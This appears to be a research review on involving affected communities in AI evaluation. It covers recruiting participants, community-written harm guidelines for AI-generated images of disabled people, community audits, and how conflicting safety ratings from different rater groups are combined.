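With random selection, organisers draw names from a list so that everyone on it has a known chance of being chosen. Nobody can fill the panel with friends, and a large draw will resemble the list even on characteristics nobody thought to measure. Random selection suits questions that call for impartiality, such as how much extra money the chain should spend on fairer hiring. But people can decline, and those with free time and confidence do so less often. A list of applicants also leaves out everyone put off by the video requirement.

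Quotas reserve seats for particular groups so that none is left out by chance, but the organiser chooses the categories and can easily choose badly. Four wheelchair users with clear speech would fill a quota for disabled applicants but couldn't tell the chain anything about its fault. Organisers may also fill a quota with whoever is easiest to reach. Citizens' assemblies often reduce that risk by drawing participants at random within each quota.

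In purposive recruitment, organisers pick people who have a particular experience. If the chain wants to know how the software fails, six people with different speech impairments will probably teach it more than a hundred applicants chosen at random. But those six people cannot show how common the failures are. The method also won't correct an organiser who has too narrow an idea of which people have relevant experience.

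An open call lets anyone volunteer, so it can reach people the organisers did not know existed. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), a study of recruitment for AI projects, lists calls made by radio, poster and loudspeaker. Online calls can also bring together people who live far apart, as one did for an African-language translation project. But open calls, like the one behind Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy, favour people with time to spare, and someone who sent one application and moved on is unlikely to see them.

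Finally, an advocacy group can represent people. Its staff may know hundreds of cases, have time to read technical documents and still be there next year. An applicant who fears being blacklisted can also stay anonymous. But the group has its own priorities and funders, and it knows best the people who came to it for help.

### The arithmetic of a small group

If the chain draws a panel of 40 at random from its applicants, each seat has a 98% chance of going to someone without a speech impairment. The chance that no member has one is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%. The chance of exactly one member with an impairment is 36%, and the chance of two or more is 19%. The chain would need a panel of 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

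A survey of 1,000 random applicants would include about 20 people with speech impairments. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error for an evenly split answer is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people who answer. That is about 3 percentage points for the whole sample, but about 22 for the people with speech impairments. If half of those 20 say the software misheard them, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

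Oversampling means recruiting more of a group than its share of the population. The chain could survey 200 applicants with speech impairments and 800 without, which would cut the group's margin of error to about 7 points. A plain average of all 1,000 answers would be misleading, because the group makes up 20% of the sample but only 2% of applicants. Reweighting corrects this by counting each member of the group as 0.1 of a person (2% divided by 20%) and everyone else as 1.225 (98% divided by 80%). The table uses assumed mishearing rates of 60% for applicants with impairments and 10% for the rest, which make the true overall rate 11%.

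| Survey of 1,000 | People from the group | Margin for the group | Expected overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20 | 22 points | 11% |
| Oversampled, plain average | 200 | 7 points | 20% |
| Oversampled and reweighted | 200 | 7 points | 11% |

The price is small, since the margin for the whole sample rises only from 3.1 to 3.4 points.

Reweighting adds no information about the group. If an ordinary survey reaches 10 people with speech impairments instead of 20, an analyst can count each one twice, but the estimate still rests on 10 answers and has a margin of error of 31 points. The analyst must also assume that people who answered resemble those who did not. Applicants whom the software misheard worst may be the least willing to fill in another form for the company. Oversampling does not solve that problem either.

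A better estimate also doesn't give the group any power. After reweighting, its answers count for 2% of the total, so a majority could outvote it as easily as the clinic's panel could outvote its one Somali speaker. The chain could publish the group's answers separately, or agree not to change how the software scores speech without the group's consent. Reserving four of the panel's 40 seats for the group would at least let its members disagree with one another in front of everyone else.

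### How AI projects recruit

Kim and colleagues examined 37 AI projects that had involved outsiders and interviewed five researchers about how they found participants. Of the projects, 24 involved people who would use the system and 23 involved people who produced or labelled its data. Only 14 involved decision subjects, the people about whom a system makes decisions, such as the supermarket's applicants. One project left out patients because its tool was for healthcare workers and patients' connection to it was less direct.

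Researchers started recruitment in 24 of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues studied, and participants started it in five. Teams most often recruited through organisations (22 projects), followed by advertising, websites and other media (17) and personal networks (10), and some used several routes. In 20 projects, the published account did not explain how the team had recruited at least one group, so readers cannot tell who never got the chance to take part. Kim and colleagues chose projects for variety, partly from earlier reviews, and stopped when they found no new kinds of recruitment, so their counts may not hold for the field as a whole.

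Interviews with five researchers help explain the pattern. All five relied heavily on people they already knew, though published papers often left this unclear. Contacting strangers brings in new people but often fails, and one interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee had left out a relevant group because approvals might have added years to the study, but later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. Companies seem to have similar trouble. Kim and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive.

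Three of the five said their nonprofit partners were no longer using the algorithms they had built together. Usually the researchers had moved to another university, or the nonprofit had changed how it collected data. Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should build lasting relationships before they need participants. But Kim and colleagues interviewed only the researchers, whom they found through their own networks.

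### Speaking for a community

When researchers recruit through organisations, the leaders of those organisations help decide who speaks. A charity run by speech therapists and a club run by people who stammer might both offer to represent the supermarket's applicants. The supermarket could ask each group whether the people it represents chose its leaders and can remove them, and whether it has asked those people about this software. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees preferred organisations with grassroots members because these organisations could bring the members themselves into a project.

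People who share a condition may still want different things. Some applicants who stammer might want to answer in writing, while others might refuse that option because asking for it would reveal a disability to a possible employer. A single spokesperson can report this disagreement but is under some pressure to hide it, since a united group bargains better. The chain would learn more by recruiting people from both sides and recording where they disagree. It could then offer the written option to everyone, so that choosing it wouldn't reveal a disability.

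Pay also affects who takes part. An unpaid panel favours people who can afford to lose a day's wages. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that the organisation that finds and supports participants must also be paid for its staff time and coordination. Money for this is hard to find, and another interviewee said that defence and security projects attract funding more easily. But an offer of payment can put people off if it comes from a stranger and looks like "weird marketing research".

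Reserved seats place a burden on small groups. If every panel in a region gives 10% of its seats to a group that is 2% of the population, its members will serve more than five times as often as everyone else. The same few people may end up explaining the same problem to one organisation after another. Some communities also remember earlier research that took up their time and gave nothing back, and one interviewee described "working in the wake of" whatever the university had done before. That interviewee advised researchers to check whether an organisation has the capacity to take part before inviting it. Kim and colleagues also recommend that researchers record refusals, which can show which communities are missing and why.

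### People nobody thought to invite

All these methods require an organiser who knows whom to look for. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, which reworked Arnstein's ladder, covers people who are much harder to identify. It defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. Indirect stakeholders need not influence a system at all. If the supermarket's vendor trained its speech recognition on podcasts, the podcasters are secondary stakeholders, but they wouldn't be on a list of applicants.

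The researchers interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three AI researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. People in these groups probably know and care more about AI than most, so the interviews show what problems exist but not how common they are. The researchers used the interviews to define three types of secondary stakeholder: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner.

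Sabrina (all names are pseudonyms) moderated an online community as a volunteer and contributed to AI training reluctantly. She knew that companies used the community's content to train language models, but she could refuse only by leaving. Fiona took a job as a paid content moderator after recruiters told her it might be slightly challenging, and then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She did not realise that her work was also training an AI system.

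Katie labelled data on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. She said most workers there skip long consent forms because "time is money". She stopped when a task involved tagging photographs of border crossings, which made her wonder what the labels were for, and she later became an activist for data workers. According to the study, people like Katie take on this activism without much support, when they are already under strain. But Falen, who labelled therapy sessions for a mental health company, was glad to help train its system, and she could swap a session that was too distressing for another.

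None of the 12 said they were reluctant to join workshops or research studies. They objected to the use of their data and labour, which companies can collect without inviting anyone to take part. The practitioners among them could explain a study's risks to its participants, and some worked hard to make their consent forms readable, but they had no comparable way to seek consent from the millions of people whose posts end up as training data.

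## How can a community define a harm so that a system can be tested for it?

Community members can describe what went wrong, but a test needs a rule that a stranger or a computer program can apply to thousands of outputs with roughly the same result each time. Developers usually write such rules themselves, and their tests can miss problems that users later run into. Twitter said it had tested its automatic image cropping for bias before using it, but users then noticed that the software favoured white faces over Black ones. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) attributes the failure to the testing procedure, because people used the tool in ways the company's team had not foreseen.

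In *Harm is not Universal*, a position paper written mostly at Microsoft Research, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) show how a team can develop a test from such failures. They worked on AI-generated images of people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, mention a review of images from 662 prompts covering ten types of disability, in which two disability experts found higher defect rates for these two groups. Xu and colleagues' failure rates may therefore overstate the problem for disabled people in general.

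### From failures to a guideline

The team began by collecting failures. Disability experts, who were researchers with long experience of working with both communities, tested DALL-E, Flux, GPT-Image, Imagen and Stable Diffusion for recurring mistakes. Other projects collect failures directly from users. *MonitrLLM* (2026), for example, describes a system that stores chatbot conversations alongside a community's own accounts of where the chatbot succeeded or failed.

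The experts then grouped the mistakes into six harms for each community:

| Images of blind people | Images of people with dwarfism |
|---|---|
| Bodies with impossible anatomy | No people at all |
| Deformed, robotic or metallic eyes | People, but nobody with dwarfism |
| Blindfolds, headsets or other out-of-place eye coverings | Adults who look like children or babies |
| Walking sticks in place of guide canes | Gnomes, elves and other fantasy characters |
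| Guide canes in the wrong position, such as pointing upwards | People in costume entertaining others |
| Braille devices or books that nobody could read by touch | Women or children with beards |

Some of these are plain errors, but others depend on how people want to be seen. Some people with dwarfism work as entertainers, so an accurate picture of them at work could still break the guideline.

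Short labels are not enough for a test, because two people can disagree about what makes an eye covering "out of place". The written guideline describes what images can show as well as what they should not. Blindfolds are acceptable in sport. Without that exception, a labeller would have to mark an accurate picture of blind athletes as harmful. A blind person's eyes may be shut or unfocused but otherwise look typical. A guide cane is usually white and may have a red strip, but a stick with candy-cane stripes is a violation.

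Two disability advocacy organisations then checked the guidelines and helped refine them. This is a good stage to ask about boundary cases, since members of a community may disagree on them. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked blind and low-vision people in the UK what a picture of a guide cane should look like. Participants disagreed about red reflective tape, so the researchers left it out of their rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. The researchers admit that dropping disputed criteria can favour the dominant view.

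### Labelling the images

Community members wrote 400 prompts for each of two groups, blind and low-vision people and people with dwarfism. The prompts described everyday scenes as the members wanted to see them, such as a person with dwarfism in uniform on the first day of a job. Xu and colleagues ran each prompt through three image generators, which produced 1,200 images per group. Five disability experts ticked every harm they saw, and an image counted as harmful if any expert ticked one. That was true of 32.2% of the images for blind and low-vision people and 37.5% of those for people with dwarfism. Standard detectors of harmful images, including LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma2, had classified all of them as safe.

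That result is stronger evidence that companies don't screen for these harms at all than that the detectors work badly. Their designers built them to catch things like hate, violence and sexual material, and gave them no information about how people hold a guide cane. If a prompt asks for a person with dwarfism and the generator draws someone of average height, the picture itself contains nothing offensive. Judging by Xu and colleagues' agreement figures, this one failure accounts for nearly all the harmful images in the dwarfism sample that several experts checked.

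To see whether the labels were reliable, three experts labelled the same 100 images for each community. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97 for dwarfism and 0.65 for blindness on whether an image was harmful. It was sometimes far lower for individual harms, at 0.41 for distorted bodies, 0.22 for adults who look like children, and zero for walking sticks. The experts still gave the same answer about walking sticks on 96% of images, which can happen when a harm is rare. If two experts each flag two images out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on the other 96 images but not on any example of the harm.

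Xu and colleagues judged the overall agreement high enough to have only one expert label each image in the full set. That seems fair for estimating how many images are harmful, but the labels are much weaker evidence of how often a generator makes adults look like children. Using one expert per image also avoids having to combine conflicting labels, but only because it doesn't record where experts would disagree.

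### Can software apply the guideline?

Once experts have labelled a set of images, a team can check whether a detector finds the same harms. Accuracy is a poor measure of this. If 30 of 100 images are harmful, a detector that flags nothing is 70% accurate but misses every harmful image. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful images that are flagged).

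Suppose a detector flags 20 of the 100 images, including 15 of the 30 harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 15/20 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of harmful images it finds, is 15/30 = 0.5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6 in this case. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that finds no harmful images scores 0. But a detector that flags all 100 images still scores 0.46, because its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1.

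Xu and colleagues first gave the detectors only the written guideline. Six of the ten general-purpose models, including GPT-5, and four of the five specialised safety detectors scored close to zero. The researchers then tried adapting the general-purpose models by adding a few labelled examples to the prompt, turning the guideline into yes-or-no questions, or training small models further on 90 images for blindness and 40 for dwarfism. The table gives the F1 scores. The scores for flagging every image are calculated from the share of harmful images in each set.

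| Method | Blindness | Dwarfism |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Flagging every image | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o with the guideline only | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o with labelled examples | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o with yes-or-no questions | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Best small model after further training | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Experts compared with one another | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The rise from 0.19 to 0.78 on dwarfism is a real improvement. GPT-4o found 95% of the harmful images, and about two-thirds of its flags were correct. The rise from 0.35 to 0.50 on blindness is much less impressive, because flagging every image would have scored almost as well. GPT-4o was more selective than that, with 55% of its flags correct, but it missed more than half of the harmful images. The two best scores also come from different methods, since asking yes-or-no questions made GPT-4o far better on dwarfism but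 worse on blindness.

More data would not necessarily close the gap. With 600 training examples, F1 rose above 0.8 for dwarfism but barely changed for blindness. The experts also agreed less about the blindness images, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the guideline or the images. Detectors of more general harms reach about 0.9. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

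### Who should write the guideline?

In this project, researchers found the failures, drafted the guidelines and labelled the images, while community members wrote the prompts and validated the result. Xu and colleagues divided the work this way to protect community members, because earlier research had warned that looking at very negative AI images can harm participants' mental health and that participants may find the work exploitative. Labelling all 2,400 images would have meant looking at more than 800 harmful ones.

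The objection is that the researchers kept most of the power to decide what counts as a harm. An organisation that receives a list of six harms can correct the wording, but is less likely to think of a seventh that the experts missed. Adults can also decide for themselves what they are willing to look at, so it is a little awkward to shield people with dwarfism from images partly because those images treat them as children. Xu and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to change a guideline.

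Other projects have limited exposure while giving communities more of the work. Johnson and colleagues held hour-long workshops with 27 people: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The researchers chose 10 or 16 images of each object in advance so that nobody had to look through hundreds. They also provided descriptions for blind participants. Participants said which images they would show the public and why, then listed what mattered most.

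The researchers also had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch, required a visual display that a blind person could not use. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, its criteria largely matched the community's. But participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Real notetakers can have a standard keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants wanted pictures to show braille, partly because it fitted their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. A model could not make that choice for them, however much information it had about notetakers. The workshops also had limits, since participants disagreed about 33% of the images and the researchers themselves turned the discussions into rubrics.

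*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) gives one representative much more authority. Two disability organisations in Kenya and one in the United States each built a library of 400 photographs showing how their members wanted to appear. Each organisation's designated lead then rated about 300 AI images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the ratings. Before training, the model's scores barely correlated with the leads' ratings. Afterwards, the rank correlation was between 0.22 and 0.50, where 1 means an identical order. Used as a filter, the trained model kept 69–90% of the images that the leads had rated as good. It also let through 20–50% of those they had rated as bad, compared with 95–100% before training.

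These results depend heavily on one person per community, the lead. Each lead consulted members before rating anything, but the scores still reflect personal taste. When one lead rated images a second time, the two sets agreed only moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54). The researchers also removed pictures of deformed bodies before the leads saw them, so the results don't show how well the model handles those.

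Building a test can also expose a community to new harms. Choksi and colleagues interviewed the same three organisations about sharing their photographs. They cite people who used image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. Each organisation adapted a standard licence to restrict how others could use its photographs, but concerns remained about how anyone would monitor or enforce the terms.

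A similar procedure works for chatbots. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), five Indian health organisations described what people ask about. Fifteen paid workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, including one about whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue fever. Native speakers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. Two AI judges rated the same answers, and their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings, so replacing the community raters with a model would change the test. But the human raters judged accuracy from general knowledge, so a fluent and dangerous answer could still get a good score. Somali-speaking parents would therefore need to work with a doctor to test the clinic's fever advice.

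### An audit by queer participants

Communities can also look for harms without building a repeatable test. For *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), the group Queer in AI held a 90-minute workshop at a European AI conference. Sixteen queer participants worked in groups of four, and each group examined one type of system: a mental health chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that sells personalised advertising, software that removes sexually explicit images, or the labelling of hateful material by paid workers. They sorted harms into four categories that other researchers had developed for online risks to children.

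| Category | What it covers | A harm that participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What a system produces, labels or promotes | Moderation software removes drag performers' pictures |
| Conduct | Behaviour that a system enables or makes normal | Advertisers exploit what a user said about coming out |
| Contact | Connections that a system creates or breaks | A flattering chatbot takes the place of a therapist |
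| Contract | The terms on which people use a system or work on it | Workers in countries that criminalise them cannot safely complain |

In all four cases, participants traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. They also found that the people most exposed to harm were the least able to challenge the terms. But the group looking at therapy chatbots added that, for someone with no safe way to see a supportive therapist, the benefit of having the chatbot might outweigh its harms.

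The worksheet may have influenced the first of these findings, because every group used it to work through the stages of development and consider who had decided that the problem needed solving. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that it could have steered the groups towards similar answers. Groups had only 30 minutes for their analysis, and all the participants had technical backgrounds in AI. The groups examined general types of system, so they could not check whether any particular product caused these harms.

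### Do communities find what technical audits miss?

The workshop cannot show whether community members find harms that a technical team would miss, because no technical team audited the same systems. Suppose a community group lists 12 harms. The group has added 3 if a technical team working separately would have found only 9 of them, and none if the team would have found all 12, but the group's list is the same in both cases. Pranav and colleagues accept this and claim only that their participants found harms consistent with the existing literature, many of which experts had already documented.

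*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct comparison. Seventeen people without technical training audited a popular model that rates how toxic online comments are. Each labelled a few comments, and software predicted how that person would label the rest and flagged topics where the person and the model were likely to disagree. Participants found problems that formal audits had already identified and some that had received little attention. For instance, the model's toxicity ratings were too low for veiled hate and too high for slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. This is good evidence that lay people can add to the published record. But the study compared their findings with past audits, not with the findings of experts who had the same tool and time, so the tool may explain some of what they found.

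*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) also lists real search engines, review sites and translation systems in which users discovered harms that expert auditors had missed. But people write about these cases because the users succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of what users overlooked. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a participatory audit of search results, found that users had grown accustomed to looking for certain kinds of error and missed others. None of these studies gave a community and a technical team the same system and equal resources.

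Until somebody runs that experiment, it makes sense to use both. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out that community audits can find cases that internal auditors miss, but often sample less systematically. It suggests that the community identify likely problems and researchers measure them. For example, the supermarket's applicants could report that the software mishears people who stammer, and researchers could then play it several hundred matched recordings. Users may need help writing reports that a company can act on, and providing that help is one purpose of the tool that Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *WeAudit*.

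### Many guidelines at once

Guidelines go out of date. A new image generator may stop making an old mistake, such as giving women beards, and start making a new one, or a community may change its mind. To simulate this, Xu and colleagues trained small models on a full guideline and then deleted one harm from it. The models still flagged the deleted harm, though less often, and their F1 scores for the other harms shifted by 16–23% on average. Adding a harm that was missing from the training data caused shifts of 18–29%, and most of the models detected the new harm noticeably worse than if they had trained on it. Teams that rely on trained detectors will probably have to retrain them after each revision. Yes-or-no questions are much easier to update, though they worked badly for GPT-4o on blindness.

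Revisions also make it hard to track progress. Adding a seventh harm to a guideline can raise a generator's failure rate even though the generator hasn't changed. Evaluators can date each version and relabel old images under the new rules, but that requires someone to look at the images again.

Xu and colleagues argue against merging every community's rules into one detector, because content that harms one group may be irrelevant to another. A blindfold is a problem in a picture of a blind office worker but normal in one of a children's party game. But if the guidelines stay separate, someone has to decide which ones apply to a prompt such as "a busy office", which names no community. Applying all of them would block too many acceptable images. If five filters each keep 90% of acceptable images and their mistakes are independent, only 59% get through all five. In the study of community scorers,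 90% was the best result for any of the three communities.

The work also grows with the number of communities. At 300 ratings each, 1,000 communities would have to supply 300,000 ratings, and organisers would have to earn each community's trust. Johnson and colleagues say their own workshops could not cover thousands of communities. They suggest that a language model could draft a rubric, a few community members check it, and researchers hold full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. That approach would have saved time on the saree and caught the notetaker with a screen. It might not have revealed the preference for braille keyboards, because a draft that allowed either keyboard would have contained no error to correct.

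## Whose judgement prevails when raters disagree?

A community-written guideline narrows the argument about what counts as harmful, but the people who apply it still often disagree. Developers usually settle on one label by showing an output to several raters (people who label outputs, for example as harmful or safe) and keeping the answer most of them gave. They use the labels to train safety filters and to score models. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report in *DICES Dataset* that three to five raters per conversation is usual.

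Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Jury Learning* that majority voting is a choice about whose labels a system should copy, and that developers seldom make this choice explicitly. A small group can lose the vote even if all its members object, as on the clinic's panel. Published tests rarely show that this has happened. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which cannot show a split verdict.

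### One joke under four rules

Suppose 100 raters judge a chatbot's joke about a minority group. Ten belong to the group, and seven of them (70%) call the joke harmful, as do 18 of the other 90 (20%). The table shows whether the joke counts as harmful under four ways of combining their answers, if the combined result must exceed 50%.

| Rule | Calculation | Label | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 25 of 100 = 25% | Safe | Misses a harm that most of the targeted group sees |
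| Equal weight for each group | (70% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 45% | Safe | Ten people supply half the result, so their mistakes count for more |
| Any group's majority can flag | 70% in one group | Harmful | Blocks a joke that 75 raters accept |
| Keep the full distribution | 70% and 20%, or 25% overall | None yet | Someone still has to decide when to block |

With only five raters from the same mix of people, there is a 59% chance that none belongs to the group, so the developer would probably never learn that the group's members object.

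Equal weighting counts each group member as five people and each other rater as 0.56 of a person. The joke still passes, because nine of the ten members would have to object to push the average above 50%. The result also depends on how the developer divides the other 90 raters. If they form nine groups of ten, each with the same 20% objecting, the average falls back to 25%.

Letting any group's majority flag an output protects the targeted group best in this case, but it causes false alarms when there are many small groups. If 30% of the people in each of eight groups would call another output harmful, no group has a majority against it, but a panel of ten people from one group still has a 5% chance of producing six or more objections. If the eight panels vote independently, there is a 32% chance that at least one of them flags the output. A single majority vote of all 80 raters would almost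 never flag it.

On a social network, a false alarm can remove a post by a member of the group the rule was meant to protect. Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group have adopted as signs of solidarity, are a common example. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) report in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that automated moderation mostly fails to tell them from hateful uses. If the group makes up 10% of raters, and 20% of the group and 70% of everyone else call a post harmful, majority voting removes it because 65% of all raters call it harmful. The group-majority rule also removes it, because groups can add flags but never take them away. Giving the group and everyone else equal weight lowers the figure to 45%, so the post stays up.

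Keeping the full distribution of ratings loses no information, but a chatbot still has to answer or refuse. A developer could block outputs when the share of raters who object passes one threshold, and send those above a lower threshold to a human reviewer. Gordon and colleagues point out that a developer can't learn from a percentage alone who disagrees or why, so the developer also has to keep the breakdown by group.

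### Do raters divide along demographic lines?

Three to five raters are too few to show how groups differ on an output. Aroyo and colleagues therefore built DICES, a collection of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For one part, 123 raters in the United States judged the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 safety questions about each, and one "yes" made that rater's verdict "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 verdicts on every conversation from people of different ages and ethnic groups. They concluded that some demographic traits influence safety judgements more than others.

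Other studies have found clear differences between groups. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared Black raters with a control pool and found high disagreement about toxicity on 12.4% of comments. The figure for LGBTQ raters was 12.5%, but disagreement about threats and profanity was below 1%. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups from 828 people in the United States. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each post, and the two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Any two panels of three would disagree sometimes, so group membership can't explain all of that. But outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and lower ones for posts about Asian people.

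Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the rating scale. Ethnicity and political views had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Yu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a single benchmark label can hide a choice about whose values define harm. Two members of Yu's team also worked on the study, so the citation is not independent support.

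Group averages can differ even when a person's group does little to predict that person's answer. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as a risk of harm to children, explained 27%. Race was not a significant predictor on its own, though it slightly affected how much weight people gave to harm to children.

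In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed DICES and two similar datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7%. Pairs of raters agreed 63–71% of the time, and that rate differed by at most 3.1 percentage points between pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

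These small percentages are compatible with large gaps on some outputs. In the joke example, group membership explains only 12% of the variation, even though members and outsiders are 50 points apart. With the same group size and overall share of objections, a 19-point gap would explain just 1.7%. Most outputs in these datasets probably divide raters much less than the joke does. Wang and colleagues also show that group differences are easier to see in averages, because individual quirks tend to cancel out as the number of raters grows, while differences that a group shares remain. In their tests, giving a model raters' demographic details barely improved its predictions of one person's answer, but it did improve its predictions of average ratings.

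*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), whose raters matched the US population by sex, age and race, found that gender and age affected the ratings. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the earlier paper's 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, allowing for some individuals being stricter than others, and found no clear effect of any demographic trait on its own. But older raters responded more strongly than younger ones to hateful words, so differences between groups may appear only for certain kinds of text.

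### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues accept that somebody's judgement has to prevail and want developers to choose it openly. In their method, jury learning, a model first learns from past labels how each rater tends to judge. The developer then specifies what kinds of people should sit on a jury of, for example, 12. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's vote and reports the median result, and the developer can look up who dissented. In the joke example, juries split evenly between members and outsiders would cast an average of 45% of their votes to flag the joke, so it would pass. Members would need eight of the 12 seats for the average jury to flag it.

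When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries this way, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset implied. Their juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. The method makes the choice of whose judgement counts visible, which is an improvement on an unexamined majority vote. But it gave the moderators the power to allocate seats, and the jurors never saw the new comments. The system only predicted their ratings, with an average error of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

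Later work has tried simpler approaches. Suvarna and colleagues treated the targeted group's ratings as correct and found that existing moderation tools matched them only 63.6% of the time on average. Ali and colleagues instead kept the disagreement in the training data. They trained seven models on toxicity ratings combined in five ways, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the models' new responses.

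| How the ratings were combined | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Unanimous cases only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating beat majority voting by 0.084, more than twice the 0.035 difference between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's. How ratings were combined therefore mattered more than the raters' gender. More training data can't be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, and did nearly as well as keeping every rating.

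However, a lower toxicity score doesn't show that minority views were preserved, because averaging the ratings, which blends those views into everyone else's, scored almost as well. To find out whether the targeted groups were better off, the researchers would have had to ask them to rate the new responses.

### The case against keeping every disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Careless answers don't reflect anyone's point of view, so keeping them would not preserve diversity. But this filter can also remove sincere raters, because someone who thought every conversation was safe would look much like someone who wasn't reading.

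Raters may also be answering different questions. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it targeted, so outsiders had to guess how other people would react. Some of the extra harm they reported may come from bad guesses. Li and colleagues told raters to rely on their own values, which makes a disagreement easier to read as a difference in values. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) notes that how researchers set up a labelling task greatly affects data quality.

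A group's average can also hide disagreement among its members. Chance, who had worked on ModelCitizens, and colleagues asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQ+ and women's networks in AI to judge posts containing slurs against their own communities. Agreement within each community was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as Cohen's kappa) between 0.06 and 0.21. Each slur had only six to nine raters, who had no training and often couldn't tell who was speaking, so some of the disagreement may come from the task. Still, this makes it hard to treat one member's answer as the community's. In the joke example, a developer who consulted a single group member would have a 30% chance of hearing that the joke was fine.

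The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a guide to each of its members. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether it matters in toxicity ratings. Adding raters' demographic details to the models did not significantly improve predictions of how individuals would label a text.

For some harms, expertise matters more than identity, as with the clinic's fever advice. In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 DICES conversations, and their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34%. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" on 30% of all conversations. The experts may have spotted dangers that other raters missed, or applied a stricter company policy. They also define the guidelines for raters, so on policy questions they were partly interpreting their own rules. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement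 either. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a study in which researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached an alpha of only 0.38.

### Telling mistakes from real differences

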